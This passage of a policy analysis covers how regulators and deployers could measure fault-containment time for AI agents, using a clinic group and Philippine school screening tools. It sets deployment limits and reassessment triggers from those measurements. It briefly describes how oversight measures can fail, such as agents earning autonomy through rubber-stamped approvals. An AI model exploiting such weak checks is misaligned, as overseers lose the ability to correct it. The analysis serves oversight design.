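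The regulator could reserve full assessments for the riskiest uses. It would need about 230 assessors for 10,000 such uses. Suppliers could run the simpler tests on everyone else by planting errors automatically and sending the results to the regulator, which would repeat a random selection of the tests, as in Gujarat. A supplier's conflict of interest would matter less if the supplier did not decide who passed and knew that the regulator might check its measurements.

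### Users who go elsewhere

An organisation that fails the test may look for a model that nobody controls. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. A clinic that was refused a model could also download an open-weight one, or its nurses could paste patients' messages into a public chatbot.

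Refusing a clinic group the agent could do more harm than allowing it, if the group switches to an unlogged chatbot. Suppose a group with weak oversight would take 20 days to contain a fault in a supplier's agent and 60 days to contain the same fault in the chatbot. The fault would add 360 serious errors with the agent and 1,080 with the chatbot. If more than a third of refused groups switched to the chatbot for all their messages, refusing them would increase the total number of errors.

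A supplier cannot prevent this, because it can't see what customers do after it turns them away, but a regulator can apply its rule to whatever model the clinic uses. Clinics have known addresses and staff who could lose their professional licences, so they are much easier to find than an anonymous attacker. Hidden use by individual nurses would be harder to detect. While preparing for another assessment, clinics could reduce it by offering staff an approved tool for low-risk work, such as drafting appointment reminders.

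## Turning a deployer's readiness into a deployment decision

Once an assessor has measured how fast a clinic group finds and stops planted faults, someone has to decide what the group may do with its agent. They can approve limited use, because a group that responds too slowly to run the agent for every patient may still be able to run it for a few hundred.

The most direct published proposal for making this decision is *Institutional Alignment Readiness* (IAR), a framework from Legara and colleagues at the Education Center for AI Research, the AI unit of the Philippine Department of Education. A team uses it to judge whether a particular institution is ready to use a particular system at a given scale. General competence is not enough, because a ministry that is good with technology may still have no specialists to see the children a new tool flags. The table lists the framework's five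 dimensions, with an invented example of a gap at the clinic group for each.

| Dimension | What the team checks | A possible gap at the clinic group |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Approvals, training and fit with daily work | Nobody knows who approves an update |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Whether the data represent the people served, and who may share them | The supplier tested the agent mostly on younger patients |
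| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers, power to override and places to refer people | The night nurse may not switch off the agent |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for upkeep after the pilot | The grant that pays for sampling ends in March |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | Privacy, consent, legal basis and ways to complain | The group has no legal basis for sending outcomes to the supplier |

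The team concludes either that the institution is not ready or that it is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or broader deployment. Some deficits block deployment, others limit its scope, and the mildest only require monitoring. For example, Legara and colleagues suggest that unresolved doubts about the legality of sharing data may block deployment, while a shortage of trained operators may still allow a pilot with tighter safeguards. They want technical staff, compliance experts, frontline operators and an outside reviewer to make the assessment before a pilot begins, because stopping becomes politically hard once people have committed money.

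### Two school projects in the Philippines

The framework grew out of two projects in a national school system. In Case A, software estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs to find children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Adding more schools took at least another six months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites and fit the work into the school calendar. The system reached about a dozen schools. Three problems held back wider use: the training data came from too few kinds of school, there were not enough ways to refer children to specialists, and the rules for sharing health-related data between offices were unsettled.

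In Case B, software analyses children's reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The team had dropped the project's original aim because the data for it did not exist. The system stayed in a limited pilot, and internal reviewers demanded five things before any wide rollout: limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, precautions against stigmatising labels, formal referral routes and a plan for changes of leadership.

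Legara and colleagues do not name the two systems, but Case A closely resembles SIGLA, a tool from the same centre that screens kindergarten pupils for malnutrition. Innovation manager Karl Satinitigan told EdTech Hub, which supported the project, that the team had finished only one of the ten schools in its pilot by November but completed the other nine by March. The ministry liked the results so much that it wanted to expand straight to all of the country's roughly 20,000 public schools, and the president, who had seen a presentation in January, was excited too. The centre replied that it was not ready and asked to try 100 schools first.

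That was probably the right answer, and waiting did less harm than it might have because schools already measure children by hand every year. Daily Tribune's *DepEd pilots AI tool to speed up nutrition screening, cut teacher workload* (2026) reports that the pilot ran alongside the traditional method, and that wider use would depend on validation results and "operational readiness".

Sabay, a speech tool that resembles Case B, may expand faster. According to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026), the department tested it in 10 schools and plans a national rollout in 2027. Sabay screens a pupil in about 14.5 minutes, while existing tools take up to two hours. Faster screening will probably send more children to specialists, so the supply of specialists may matter more to the rollout than the quality of the speech model.

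### What the framework leaves open

Legara and colleagues conclude that both systems stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons. This is only partly convincing for the photo tool, because its training data were too narrow and a test on pupils from other regions could have measured how much that mattered. The missing referral routes are better evidence for the framework, since no test of a model would reveal them.

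Both cases also come from the centre that wrote the framework, which Legara runs. An outside team might have attributed more of the delay to the tools. The cases show that readiness concerns slowed the rollout, but not that the delay prevented harm, because neither includes a school that went ahead unprepared. Legara and colleagues accept that two cases do not validate the framework as a measuring instrument, and want independent teams to try it in other sectors and countries first.

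They deliberately set no thresholds or weights, so two teams could look at the same clinic group and disagree on whether its night cover calls for a pilot or a refusal. Their list of indicators omits a timed response to a fault and a tested rollback, and they mention incident response mainly as a duty of the supplier. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a 2026 paper with a checklist for organisations, includes rollback, detailed logs and human review. But a group that restores the old version in three hours and one that needs three weeks could both tick the box for having a rollback procedure.

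### Two decision rules

A regulator could use deployers' measured response times in two ways. Under a *pass-both rule*, the model must pass its tests and the deployer must pass its own, for example by containing a planted fault within 20 hours. This rule is easy to explain and hard to bargain over. But it would let a group that takes 19 hours use the agent for all its patients and bar a group that takes 21 from using it at all, though their patients face almost the same risk. A group that has passed also gains nothing from getting faster.

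Under a *scaling rule*, a deployer with better oversight is allowed a larger scope. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil, the oil company, does something similar with its own AI agents. The company first rates what an agent can do on a five-level scale, which sets a ceiling on the agent's independence. Reviewers then choose how much independence to allow, based on the risk, whether staff can reverse the agent's actions and how ready the organisation is.

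One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at the fourth level, where people set goals and no longer supervise each step. The company keeps it at the third, where a person approves important actions, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. ExxonMobil could restrict the system to giving advice, or raise it to the fourth level as rollback improves. Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise them, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues explain these decisions well, but they do not compare failures with and without the limits.

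The problem with the scaling rule is that it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk continuously, illustrates this with a budget shared between data, hardware and models. If only the total counts, a model can exceed its share as long as the hardware leaves enough of its own unused. For the clinic group, a quick rollback could make up for a model that makes more mistakes. That is reasonable for ordinary errors, but good logs shouldn't make up for a night nurse having no authority to stop the agent.

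The two rules work better together. The model and the deployer would each have to meet a few minimum conditions, such as that the model cannot cause a catastrophe and that a nurse can switch it off. Above that minimum, the measured containment time would determine how widely the group may use the agent. This would also fit how Legara and colleagues treat their five dimensions, which they call "independently necessary" even though a gap in one may only limit a deployment. Both can be true if an institution needs some of each dimension, and more as the deployment grows.

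### A daily limit for the clinic group

The formula for the harm a fault adds can be turned round to give a limit on traffic. If the regulator decides how many excess serious errors it will tolerate from one fault, then:

permitted messages a day = tolerated excess errors ÷ (excess error rate × time to containment)

The clinic's fault raises the rate of serious errors from 1 in 5,000 messages to 1 in 500, an increase of 0.0018 per message. If the regulator tolerates 10 excess errors per fault, the limit for a group that contains faults in 6 hours (a quarter of a day) is 10 ÷ (0.0018 × 0.25), or about 22,000 messages a day.

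| Time to containment | Permitted messages a day | Decision for a group with 10,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 22,000 | Full deployment |
| 20 hours | 6,700 | Two-thirds of messages |
| 2 days | 2,800 | About a quarter of messages |
| 20 days | 280 | A pilot with about 3% of messages |

The regulator has to choose the limit of 10 errors, because no calculation can determine it. The 20-hour group would qualify for full deployment if the limit were 15, as it was in the group's own safety case.

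It also matters when timing starts. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, proposes the time from detection to containment as one of five criteria for judging a deployment. At the clinic, finding the fault takes longer than any later step, so a limit based only on the time after detection would be far too generous.

The clinic's real limit is the lowest of those that apply to it, which may not be this one. Five nurses can clear 75 referrals an hour, which corresponds to about 12,500 messages a day, so the fastest group could not use its allowance of 22,000 without hiring. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on agents that write software, similarly treats an agent's independence as limited by an organisation's money, tolerance for risk and human attention all at once.

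### If the assumptions are wrong

An assessor can measure containment time in drills but must guess the error rate during a future fault, and the permitted volume depends heavily on that guess.

| Serious errors during the fault | Limit if contained in 6 hours | Limit if contained in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 625 |
| 1 in 500 | 22,000 | 280 |
| 1 in 250 | 10,500 | 130 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,100 | 50 |

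The fast group keeps its full deployment until the fault rate reaches about 1 in 240 or containment takes a little over 13 hours. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two without changing that decision, but not both. If the fault rate is 1 in 250 and containment takes 12 hours, the limit falls to about 5,300 messages. The slow group belongs in a pilot in every row, so the regulator can be much surer about refusing it full deployment than about granting it to the fast group.

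An average containment time can also mislead. Suppose the fast group takes 6 hours nine times out of ten, but the tenth time nobody answers the phone and the fault lasts five days. The average is about 17 hours, which gives a limit of 7,700 messages a day. At that limit, the five-day fault would add 69 serious errors. Keeping it to 10 serious errors would require a limit of 1,100 messages a day. A regulator should therefore base the limit on how long containment takes on a bad night, or insist that the group fix its night cover before it gets a larger allowance.

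A more serious problem is that containment time may depend on message volume. Suppose the slow group needs 20 days because it waits for complaints, and about 400 seriously wrong answers have to go out before enough patients complain. If the regulator cuts the group's traffic to 280 messages a day, those 400 answers take nearly two years to accumulate, and the fault still causes 360 excess errors, as many as at full volume. The limit works as intended only if the 20 days are set by something independent of traffic, such as a log review every three weeks.

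An assessor should therefore run the drill at the volume the group would be allowed. A pilot also needs closer checking than a full service. With 280 messages a day, nurses could read every answer in about 19 hours of work. If they recognised 70% of serious errors, they would on average find the first one within about three days of the fault. Nurses could not read every answer in a larger deployment, which is a good reason to start small.

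A limit on volume also protects the public better than it protects each patient. If both groups have one such fault a year, a message to the slow group has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of getting a seriously wrong answer, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for the fast group. Patients in the slow group's pilot face the extra risk, so the group should tell them and let them choose a nurse instead.

### When one error is too many

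Where a single error could cause a catastrophe, even quick containment comes too late. The tolerated number of errors is therefore zero, which makes the permitted volume zero too. Mistakenly using the formula with 10 tolerated errors would let a deployer with a containment time of one minute handle 8 million messages a day.

The rule would still fail if a regulator tolerated a small chance of catastrophe, say 1 in 1,000 per fault. The 6-hour group could then handle about two messages a day. At that volume, even without a fault, the agent's normal rate of 1 serious error in 5,000 would cause a catastrophe about every six years. The regulator would have to rely instead on tests of the model and limits on the system's tools and access.

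Many irreversible actions are less serious than this, such as a payment to the wrong person. An organisation may accept a few of them, but it then has to count them together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes software that keeps a running total of the irreversible actions taken by a fleet of agents and blocks any that would push the total over a limit. When separate checks judged each action alone, they approved every one, and the total overshot the limit by up to 48 times. The software kept the total within the limit whenever it weighted each action correctly, but how to set those weights remains unsolved. A regulator that allows 100 clinic groups 10 errors each also has to count them together, because one faulty update could use up all 100 allowances at once.

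### When to reopen the decision

A permission based on measurements is valid only while those measurements still describe the group. Legara and colleagues want the team to repeat its assessment at every staging decision, but a group that has reached full deployment may have no stages left, so certain events should also reopen the decision. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the EU, lists such events, including a supplier changing the underlying model and a system being used for a new kind of decision. The clinic group's list might look like this:

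| Event | What is now in doubt | Limit until the group has new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model | Whether nurses and the monitor recognise its errors | The new model answers a small share of messages, and the old one answers the rest |
| The agent gains permission to cancel prescriptions | How much harm one error does | A nurse approves every cancellation |
| Two of the five nurses leave | Waiting times and containment time | 6,000 messages a day, which keeps three nurses as busy as five were |
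| A drill takes 3 days instead of 6 hours | Containment time | 1,900 messages a day |

The group need not repeat every test each time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. In its example, a company tests a trading agent in calm markets, which then become chaotic. The agent is the same and the test results are still valid, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone, so the software cuts its trading limits or requires a person's approval. Similarly, the clinic group's drill from August may be weak evidence of its readiness for a flu epidemic in January, although its contract for keeping the old version still applies. Shajari has tried the method only in simulated trading, where computers can observe most of the relevant changes, whereas a regulator's computers would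 not detect that two nurses had resigned.

The group has little reason to report the resignations if reporting them will cut its traffic. The supplier can report new versions and wider permissions because it controls them, but only unannounced drills are likely to reveal that staff have left.

A sudden cut in the limit can itself cause harm. If a failed drill lowers the limit from 10,000 messages a day to 1,900, the other 8,100 still need answers, and the five nurses can write only about 1,800 a day by hand. If the agent is working normally, the regulator could give the group a week or two to repeat the drill before the lower limit applies, but the group still has to stop a faulty agent at once.

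Raising a limit should take longer than lowering one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, recommends that a pilot have one observable condition for expanding it and another for abandoning it, so that the firm does not keep paying for a pilot that drags on. The slow clinic group might raise its limit from 280 messages to 2,800 once it has contained several planted faults within two days, and stop using the agent if it cannot do so within six months.

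It has to be hard for a deployer to qualify for expansion through careless oversight. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent earns more independence in a skill partly by needing few corrections from people. But a nurse who approves everything also makes few corrections, so an agent could gain independence because nobody was checking its work. The clinic group should have to show that its nurses still find errors planted to test them before a low correction rate counts in its favour.
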